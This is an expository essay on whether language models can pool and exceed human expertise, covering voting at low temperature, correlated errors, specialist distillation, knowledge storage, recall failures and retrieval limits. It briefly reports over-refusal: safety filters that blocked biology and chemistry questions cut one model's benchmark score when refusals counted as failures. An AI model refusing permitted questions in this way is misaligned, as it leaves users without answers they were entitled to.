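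A language model's probabilities work like a tally of the experts' answers. If three of the five experts write "yes" to a question and two write "no", the model learns to give "yes" a probability of 60%. If it then picks its answer at random according to those probabilities, the result is equivalent to asking one of the experts at random, so the model is right 60% of the time overall and gains no accuracy from pooling their answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that when all experts contribute equally to every question, the score of a model that answers this way is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

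What changes the result is a setting called temperature, written τ, which controls how random the choice of token is. It turns each probability p into

p^(1/τ) / Σ p^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the options. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At τ = 0.25, a split of 60% to 40% becomes 84% to 16%, and as τ approaches zero the model always gives its most probable answer. That answer is the one most of the experts gave, so a model at very low temperature reports the result of the vote and is right 68% of the time.

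Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on chess, where ratings make it easy to compare a model with the people it imitates. They trained small models of 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The training data showed each game only as a line of text listing the moves and the result, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500, and so did one trained on players rated up to 1300. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared.

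The gain came mostly from a few moments in each game. A weak player often chooses reasonable moves but then blunders at a point that decides the game. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is usually not a blunder. In evaluations with the chess program Stockfish, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions.

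A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. Stronger players know things that a vote among weaker players can't supply. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, concludes that such a model is a tool for extracting what a group already knows. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that their result gives no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

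Abreu and colleagues ran a more controlled test with facts instead of moves. They took a network of real facts and replaced all the names with fictional ones, so that no model could already have been trained on these facts. Then they simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest, such as the wrong country. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs stating the experts' beliefs, both true and false. With 100 experts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20%, the accuracy of a single expert, at a temperature of 1.

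A vote can pick the right answer even when each voter is usually wrong, if the question has many possible answers, as these did. The right answer then only has to be more common than any other, which couldn't happen on a yes-or-no question if most voters were wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that voting can work in such cases because correct answers agree with each other while wrong ones scatter. The paper is about groups of AI models, but the explanation applies equally to the simulated experts. If 100 experts name the capital of an invented country, about 20 give the right city. If the other 80 spread evenly over 40 wrong cities, each of those gets two votes.

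### When people make the same mistakes

Real people's mistakes do not scatter like this, and correlated errors survive a vote. As with human groups, the average of n estimates has an error variance of σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], where ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of m fully independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent sources that n correlated ones are worth:

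m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 100 sources and ρ = 0.5, m is 100/50.5, or about two. m never exceeds 1/ρ, however many sources are added. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of only 0.1, whose vote is about as steady as that of ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

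Correlated errors can make a majority much less accurate. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates how often a majority is right by treating correlated voters as a smaller number of independent ones. By this approximation, if 100 people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, the majority is right about 61% of the time, which is barely better than one person alone.

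A single correlation figure doesn't show where the correlation comes from, though, and that affects whether a larger crowd helps. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them, 70% of people know the answer. The other 20 concern a popular misconception, and only 20% of people get them right. The average person scores 60. A very large crowd answering by majority vote scores 80, because it gets all the ordinary questions right and all the misconceptions wrong. *Odds Law* proves a general version of this result. A larger crowd still gets closer to the truth when people's shared influences only make the vote noisier, but adding voters cannot help when those influences push most people towards the wrong answer.

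A model at low temperature would give the popular wrong answer to those 20 questions every time, so it would be wrong more consistently than the people it learned from. People also copy text, which is a complication that elections don't have. If a thousand websites reprint one article, their errors have a correlation of 1 and together they provide only as much evidence as one source, but training a model on all the copies gives that article a thousand votes. Asking several models and taking the majority answer doesn't easily solve this, because models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

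### Relying on whoever knows the topic

Averaging gives everyone equal weight on every subject, even though pooling is attractive because people know about different subjects. Lawyers know more about law than cryptographers do, and they also write more about it. Text on a legal question therefore comes disproportionately from people who know the answer, and a model that imitates the text will tend to imitate them, even if nobody has labeled the experts.

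Abreu and colleagues state a condition for this to work, their Theorem 2.1, for two experts a and b. If a model that imitates the mixture is to transcend both, then on average over the test questions

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0.

r_a(x) is expert a's expected reward on question x, and g(a | x) is again a's share of the text about x. In words, each expert has to write more about the questions they answer better.

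Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own topic and 50% on the other's, and the test covers the two topics equally. Either of them alone scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own topic, the lawyer's lead on a legal question is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in accuracy and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in share of the text. The product is 0.24. On cryptography both differences are negative, so their product is 0.24 again and the condition holds. The mixture is right

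0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%

of the time on both topics, twelve points better than either person. If the two write equally on both topics, the difference in shares is zero, and so is the expectation. The mixture is then right 70% of the time, and the gain has vanished.

The gain in this example doesn't depend on lowering the temperature, but lowering it helps further if each person always gives the same answer to the same question. The lawyer's answer is then the most common one on every legal question, so the model always gives it and is right 90% of the time. The model matches each expert on their own topic but still doesn't beat them.

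The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The mixture beats a only if E[g(b | x) × (r_b(x) − r_a(x))] is positive, and beats b only if the same expression with a and b exchanged is positive. Adding the two expressions gives the theorem's condition, but their sum can be positive even when one of them is negative. Suppose the lawyer also knows cryptography and is right 90% of the time on both topics, while everything else stays the same. The expectation is still positive, at 0.12, but the mixture scores 86%, which is lower than the lawyer's score.

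To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 clusters, which served as subjects. They used a number α, varied between 0.8 and 1, to set how closely the simulated experts kept to what they knew. An expert who is right about a fraction s of a cluster writes down a given fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). People who know nothing about a subject therefore write nothing about it at α = 1, but at α = 0.8 they write about it a fifth as often as someone who knows all of it. The model's accuracy rose steadily with α. Even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they kept to the subjects they knew.

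How well the open web meets this condition must depend on the subject. Almost everyone who writes about chip layout designs chips, but plenty of people write about diets and vaccines, and those who know most may produce only a small share of that text. Selection should therefore work best for obscure technical subjects, where a person outside the field also has most to gain from a model. The wording of a question can also help, since x is all the text before the answer. A question in a lawyer's vocabulary resembles the text that lawyers write, so the answer should be more like theirs.

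Combining, unlike averaging and selection, can work even when nobody wrote down the right answer. In the same study, a model answered some questions that required one fact from each of two experts, though far less reliably than questions about single facts. Abreu and colleagues add that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", which would cover abilities that no contributor had.

### Paying experts to teach a model

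AI companies now pay experts for their knowledge as well as using what they publish. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters advertise $400 an hour to attorneys for work that involves no client, and companies such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers to teach and grade models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) that, according to Mercor, about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

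On one project the article describes, a few hundred people wrote examples of questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. One of the writers, whom the article calls Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. She joined because she needed the money, and the project stopped without warning two days later.

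Developers now train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have instead spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write detailed criteria for such work. A program can then check each attempt against those criteria.

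In the mixture formula, paying a cryptographer for ideal answers raises the cryptographer's share g of the text on cryptography, and selection depends on that share. A list of criteria can take a model beyond imitation. Experts can often recognise a better answer than they would have written, so a model trained against their criteria may give better answers than they would. However, the criteria can only contain what the expert can put into words, so tacit knowledge remains hard to collect. The model may also learn to satisfy the list without doing the job well.

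It is hard to say how much of current models' ability comes from this work. Hourly rates and headcounts show that developers expect the work to be worth the money, but these figures don't measure how much it improves the models. Developers may also need fewer people than the figures suggest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese model of that name, describes training on tasks that are hard to check, with the model itself grading the attempts against written criteria. Its developers found that a small but varied set of human annotations was enough, because the model could apply its own reasoning to the grading.

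### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

Developers have also started to imitate the human division of labour. They take copies of one model, train each to specialise in a subject such as mathematics or programming, and then use the specialists to teach a single general model. Like human specialists, these models can be weaker outside their own field. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which covers tasks such as reading text in images and operating a computer's interface, each specialist led in its own domain and trailed in the others.

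The teaching method is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that another (the teacher) assigns to each token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a version with more than ten teachers. The student writes its own answer to a problem. The teacher for that subject reads the answer and, at every position, works out which tokens it would have considered likely there. Training then reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities, using the quantity

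Σ w_i × D_KL(student ‖ teacher i).

Each weight w_i sets how much teacher i counts. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability) over the tokens the student might write. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the logarithm is log 10 ≈ 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. When the two models agree exactly, the divergence is zero.

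A student that only reads its teachers' answers gets no practice at recovering from its own errors, and an early slip can lead it into text unlike anything it has trained on. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for having the student write the answers instead. It describes using this method with twelve teachers. Each problem goes to exactly one of them, so the teachers' share of the computation in this stage doesn't grow with their number. Coordinating human specialists, by contrast, takes more work as more of them join a team.

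Developers disagree about how narrow the teachers should be. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that training many narrow specialists took a lot of resources and added little, so its developers used two broad teachers, one for reasoning and one for acting as an agent. Developers also have to decide how much of a teacher's output the student should copy. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4's student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, while a method that needs less compute would use only the token the student wrote. The survey suggests that ignoring the other tokens may do more harm when a student has many teachers.

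The most careful comparison comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*. Starting from two small open models, they trained specialists in mathematics, science, programming, following instructions and using tools. They distilled these into one student, and separately trained a model on all five subjects at once. The scores are averages over eight tests.

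| | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 42.0 |
| Best single specialist, on all subjects | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Student distilled from the five specialists | 63.3 | 53.2 |
| One model trained on all subjects at once | 62.3 | 54.6 |
| Each specialist, on its own subject only | 63.9 | 53.8 |

The student clearly beat each of its teachers on the full set of tests, so it meets the criterion for transcendence. It did so almost entirely by selection. The teachers averaged slightly higher than the student on their own subjects, as expected when training rewards the student only for agreeing with them. For the smaller model, distillation took 741 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 5,220 hours to train the five specialists.

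The Chinese company Xiaomi reports better results in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), where its distilled student matched or exceeded the strongest teacher in most domains. Xiaomi's method rewards the student for the quality of its final result as well as for agreeing with the teacher, so the student can earn reward by departing from a teacher that is wrong. Wu and colleagues did not reward the quality of final results in their distillation, which may explain the difference.

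With 8 billion weights, the model that trained on everything at once beat the mathematics specialist by about seven points on competition mathematics, although it had practised on only about two thirds as many mathematics problems. Training in science and programming had evidently helped it with mathematics. Mathematics also helped with science. In the smaller model, mathematics training alone raised the score on a hard science test almost as much as science training did. But other subjects interfered with each other. Training the smaller model to follow instructions lowered its score for using tools by nearly ten points. A model that learns several fields can therefore outperform a specialist in one of them, but only if the fields have enough in common.

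Wu and colleagues also tested whether joining the specialists let the smaller model solve problems it could not solve before. It did not in competition mathematics, where the starting model solved about as many problems as the joined models when each had 32 attempts per problem. The joined models were more likely to be right on the first attempt, which is useful, but the starting model could already find those answers some of the time. All five teachers were copies of the starting model and had no separate sources of knowledge to learn from. Specialists trained on different bodies of knowledge would have more to teach each other, and larger models might too.

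### "Experts" that are not specialists

In the "mixture of experts", a common design for language models, an "expert" is a block of weights rather than a person with specialist knowledge. A language model consists of many layers that process a text in sequence. In this design, a layer contains dozens of experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore store a great deal without using all its weights for every token. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

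Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that three open models mostly use the same blocks for different subjects, rather than one block for law and another for biology. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, grouped into nine areas such as physics, the humanities, and business and law, and recorded which blocks the router favoured for each area. They measured the overlap between two areas by dividing the number of blocks used by both by the number used by at least one, so that 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same blocks. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, while two random choices of eight blocks from 64 would score about 0.07.

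In the layers that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, a core of two to five blocks received between 30% and 70% of the router's weighting, whatever the subject. Those blocks handled common words such as "the" and "in", along with words that frame a question, such as "suppose". Technical terms went to a varying set of other blocks. When Wang and colleagues switched off the core in a single layer of one model, the model's share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and it often gave no answer.

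The switching-off test is weaker than it looks, because Wang and colleagues did not systematically compare it with switching off other blocks, and disabling any heavily used part of a model would probably do damage. They also recorded the router's choices mainly at the last token of each question, which could exaggerate the overlap because a multiple-choice question in law may look much like one in chemistry at that point. Some knowledge of particular subjects may well sit in the less used blocks, but the models do not have a separate set of blocks for each subject. A question that touches both law and chemistry goes through largely the same blocks as a question about either one.

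## What one model knows and how reliably it recalls it

Specialists have written exams to measure how much of their knowledge a single model has, and the best models now do very well on them. Most of the questions cover a single fact or problem in clear technical language. A model that passes may still fail to recall the same knowledge when a question calls for it in an unusual way.

### Exams written by specialists

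GPQA, a test by David Rein and colleagues, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting problems they later identified. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average.

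Guessing alone would score 25%, so someone who knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest would score s + (1 − s)/4. If everyone answered this way, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. Access to the web therefore does little for people who lack the background to use what they find.

Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two specialists both answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These scores are good evidence of breadth, because a single model gives the specialists' answer in three sciences, while a person trained in one of them would probably do little better than chance on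 the hardest questions in the other two. The scores don't show how far the models are ahead of specialists, because the specialists' 65% refers to all 448 questions, and Diamond leaves out every question that either specialist missed.

Users may not get all of this knowledge. Anthropic's safety filters block some questions about biology and chemistry, and a weaker model can then answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to about 56% when the testing company Vals AI counted such refusals as failures.

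*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, including law, materials science and classical ballet. Nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions supplied the questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds. Another asks which syllables of a psalm end in a consonant, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Biblical Hebrew. Contributors first had to try their questions on leading models, and could submit only those the models got wrong. About 13,000 questions passed this filter in more than 70,000 attempts, and reviewers with graduate degrees then narrowed them down.

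Early scores, such as GPT-4o's 2.7%, are hard to interpret because the organisers had filtered out most questions that such models could answer. Later progress is more informative. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, both with tools such as web search. The highest possible score is well short of 100%. When Phan and colleagues had other experts check samples of the questions, the experts disagreed with the official answer to an estimated 15.4% of questions, and to about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health.

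There is no good human score to compare with these. *ReThinker* (2026) puts human experts above 90%, but that figure is hard to reconcile with that rate of disagreement and could only describe people answering questions in their own speciality. Nobody could expect to do well on questions about both hummingbirds and Hebrew. The exam also measures more than knowledge. *ReThinker* classes 45% of the text-only questions as mathematics, where a model has to work out the answer.

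### Is the model as good as the best specialist?

A model could pass all these exams and still know less about each field than its leading researchers, though this no longer seems true in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians. It also contributed to a problem about prime numbers that specialists had worked on for years. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186.

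The same model scored much lower on life sciences tests: 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, 49.3% on OpenAI's internal test of medicinal chemistry, and 60.3% on LifeSciBench. Without specialists' scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether a leading geneticist would do better, but the results do show that a model with near-perfect marks on GPQA can still often fail at more realistic work.

Part of the gap comes from the kinds of questions an exam can include. Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions and requires short answers that are easy to check. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when an instrument gives odd readings, and much of that skill is tacit. Phan and colleagues themselves say that a high score would not show that a model can do research on its own.

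### How much the weights can hold

To measure storage, researchers count bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a fact with D equally likely values carries log₂ D bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew each person's birth date at random from 67,200 possibilities, and likewise a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a degree subject from 100 and an employer from 263. One person's details therefore contain

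log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits.

Because the details were random, a model could not infer them and had to store them. After 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight, or one person's details in about 23 weights. After only 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight.

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights holds 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain combined. In their experiments, the mixture-of-experts design lowers capacity by a factor of only 1.3. If that carries over to much larger models, DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 trillion weights could hold about 2.5 trillion bits, more than 170 times as much as the 7-billion-weight model.

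Other estimates of capacity vary by more than a factor of four, though they don't measure quite the same quantity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on uniformly random data and got 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 using random labels. A different kind of estimate suggests a lower capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. The largest open models are larger than that, so even on this estimate, capacity is no longer the main obstacle to storing much of what experts have written down.

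### Rare facts

In a model's training data, expert writing is mixed with a much larger amount of advertising, gossip and repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding seven tokens of useless text for every useful one. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored only a twentieth as much of the useful information as it did without the useless text. With 1,000 appearances, the useless text reduced storage by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special token at the start of the useful text, much as a web address marks an article from Wikipedia, shrank the reduction at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned during training, without being told, that text with this marker was worth storing.

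*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found the same dependence on frequency in real data. Models answered a question correctly more often when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to be competitive on questions with little support in the training data.

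This is a problem for the idea of a model as a pool of expertise, because experts write most of the text on obscure technical subjects, but there is very little of it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists niche expertise among the kinds of knowledge that models retain less reliably, along with facts about rare people and places and anything written mainly in a language with little text online.

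### Why wording matters

Repeating a rare fact is not enough to ensure that a model can use it. In an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of these people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. Models that had seen one biography per person, always with the facts in the same order, could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. The figure rose to 96.6% when the models had seen five biographies per person, with different wordings and the sentences in different orders.

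To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used a simple classifier to try to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. Such a classifier can find a fact only if the model represents it in a straightforward way. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier could almost never identify the employer from the internal state at the person's name. It could do so only just before the biography mentioned the employer, after the model had processed details such as the birth date and university. The model had in effect learned that someone born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, works for this company, so a question that gives only the name lacks the necessary cues. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier could identify all the details as soon as the name had appeared.

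A chemical property that one paper reports in one sentence is like a person with a single biography. Models should recall such facts more reliably than the 9.7% suggests, because varied biographies of some people also made the model much better at answering questions about people with only one. Presumably it had learned to attach facts to names in general. Developers can also have another model rewrite the training text in several ways, and the rewriting model doesn't need to know the facts beforehand. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) used a large collection of web text that Nvidia had partly rewritten in this way. In Nvidia's own tests, models trained on this collection scored three and seven points higher than models trained on two well-known collections without rewriting, though Nvidia also filtered its text differently.

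### Facts that run only one way

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question whose answer is A. For instance, a model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the curse more exactly: the model has learned that A stands in relation R to B, but fails to get from B to A by the inverse relation. The more exact definition matters because some statements have no valid reversal; for example, "Oasis is a band" does not make Oasis the answer to "Which one is a band?"

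The likely cause is the order in which models process text. Training on "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" makes "Boardwalk" more probable after "Oasis", but it doesn't make "Oasis" more probable after "Boardwalk". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on invented facts. The models had learned what an inverse relation was but still failed, and the failure largely disappeared when they were trained on facts in both orders.

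Training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in also help. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested several and found that they work only if training makes the model predict the first name in the fact as well as the last. Even then, the model seems to store the fact separately for each direction rather than as one fact it can use either way.

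For well-known facts the reversal curse is now mild, since the web usually states them in both orders. It matters more for pooling expertise, because a paper on a new method typically introduces the method and then describes what it can do, while someone with a problem needs to get from the problem to the method. If only a handful of papers mention the method, the model may never have seen the connection in that direction.

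### Stored but not recalled

A model's wrong answer doesn't show whether the fact is missing from its weights or the model failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these cases without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each, they showed the model the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue the sentence, or to answer a direct question about the fact. Each model answered eight times, without written reasoning. If more than half of its gradable answers to either task were right, they counted the fact as stored.

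Then they removed the article and asked the model four ordinary questions about the fact, two in each direction. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it answered each question correctly more than half the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest of the 13 models in the study, had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. Such models still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without written reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Among much smaller models, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights had not stored most of the facts, while the version with 27 billion weights had stored most of them but often could not recall them. Making models larger therefore mainly increases how much they store.

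The older explanation for models' errors on rare facts was that models never learn them. The results for Gemini 3 Pro compare facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without written reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with written reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

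The model had stored nearly all the rare facts but could directly recall fewer than two thirds of those. Written reasoning recovered about half of the rest, even though a question such as where a band first played requires no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues think that writing about related matters helps the model find the fact, as it helps people who have a name on the tip of their tongue. As evidence, they report that models designed for written reasoning used it to recover 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning had worked mainly by deduction or lucky guesses.

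Reversed questions fit the same pattern. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Written reasoning reduced this gap from nine points to two. Reversing multiple-choice questions made them no harder. The model could recognise "Oasis" among four bands even when it could not produce the name.

The gap between storing and knowing is partly a matter of definition. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four other tests. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four would pass them all only 75% of the time. The comparisons between common and rare facts are more reliable because they apply the same standard to both. The test facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers make sure to include in training and which many other sites copy. Even its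 least popular pages may be better known to models than the average journal article, so the specialist literature could contain many more facts that models have never stored.

### Confident wrong answers

Specialists will often say when they don't know something, but models frequently make up an answer instead. Ordinary exams encourage this because a guess can only raise the score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, gives a point for each right answer, takes one away for each wrong answer, and gives nothing when the model declines to answer. A model that is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p) points on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score only if p is above one half.

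In late 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on this test, at 39% each. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, and Grok 4 to 64%. On a scale from −100 to 100, this works out at

39 − 0.81 × 61 ≈ −10

for GPT-5 and about zero for Grok 4. Only three leading models scored above zero at the time. By June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40. Its successor Fable 5.1 did no better. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5, which cancelled out what it gained by attempting more. Together, the figures imply that Fable 5 got roughly 63% of the questions right and 23% wrong, and declined the rest.

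That is a large improvement in under a year, but a consultant who gave a confident wrong answer to nearly one hard question in four would lose most of their clients. A chemist will often notice a model's mistakes about chemistry, but people get the most from a broad model when they ask about fields they don't know, where they can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### Search as a remedy

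A model that recalls rare facts poorly can look them up, since a search can find a fact even if only one web page contains it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found in 2022 that retrieving documents made answers depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, search and other tools raised Claude Mythos Preview's score moderately, from 56.8% to 64.7%, according to a web page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, that reproduces Anthropic's results. This gain understates the value of search in ordinary use, since Phan and colleagues removed questions that were easy to answer by searching.

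Many search systems work by vector similarity. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of d numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It also turns the query into a vector of the same length. The system then scores each document by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. Unlike keyword search, this can find a page on "spectacles" for someone who typed "glasses". It is also fast, because the system computes the document vectors in advance.

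Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a fixed vector length restricts which sets of documents such a system can return. Suppose there are n documents, and for every possible set of k of them there should be some query that returns exactly that set. Suppose also that documents in the set must beat all others by a score of at least 2γ, so that small errors don't change the result. All vectors have length 1. The number of possible sets, C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!), must then satisfy

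C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

The proof starts with two different sets, a document i that is only in the first, and a document j that is only in the second. The first set's query must score i well above j, and the second set's query must score j well above i, which is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many queries.

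Taking logarithms gives the smallest vector length that could work. With γ = 0.1 and ten billion documents, the system needs at least 90 numbers per vector to return any set of ten documents, 809 for any set of 100, and 7,137 for any set of 1,000. Web search mostly uses vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the longest vectors in research have about 4,096.

These numbers look alarming only for long lists. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) shows that the necessary vector length grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, and Weller and colleagues' formula gives the same growth rate. For sets of ten, a collection ten times larger needs only about ten more numbers in each vector. If vector length were the only problem, finding two or three documents should be easy.

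Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short texts about what people like, with queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query had two relevant texts, and together the queries covered nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 texts. The best embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the relevant texts among their top 100 results. With only the 46 texts to search, the best model still found fewer than 60% of the relevant ones in its top two results, although Weller and colleagues showed that they could solve this version perfectly by directly adjusting vectors of just 12 numbers. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) finds that retrieval also falls far short of what the document vectors would allow on more realistic tests, and explains that turning queries into the right vectors is hard to learn.

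Other kinds of search do better on LIMIT, though they have weaknesses too. Keyword search scored almost perfectly but lost 89% of its performance on the small version of LIMIT when Weller and colleagues replaced words with synonyms. Systems that keep several vectors per text did much better than those that keep one. Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections, a single vector would have to be exponentially long to rank every relevant document first, while a set of vectors of manageable size would be enough. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that common retrieval systems have blind spots for particular people, places or things.

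LIMIT is artificial, and most everyday searches are for documents that are already related to each other. The failures matter more for questions that cross fields. Someone who wants to know whether a result in metallurgy solves a problem in dentistry needs two documents that probably nobody has put together before, and little in an embedding model's training would place both near the same query.

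### Reading everything, and searching again

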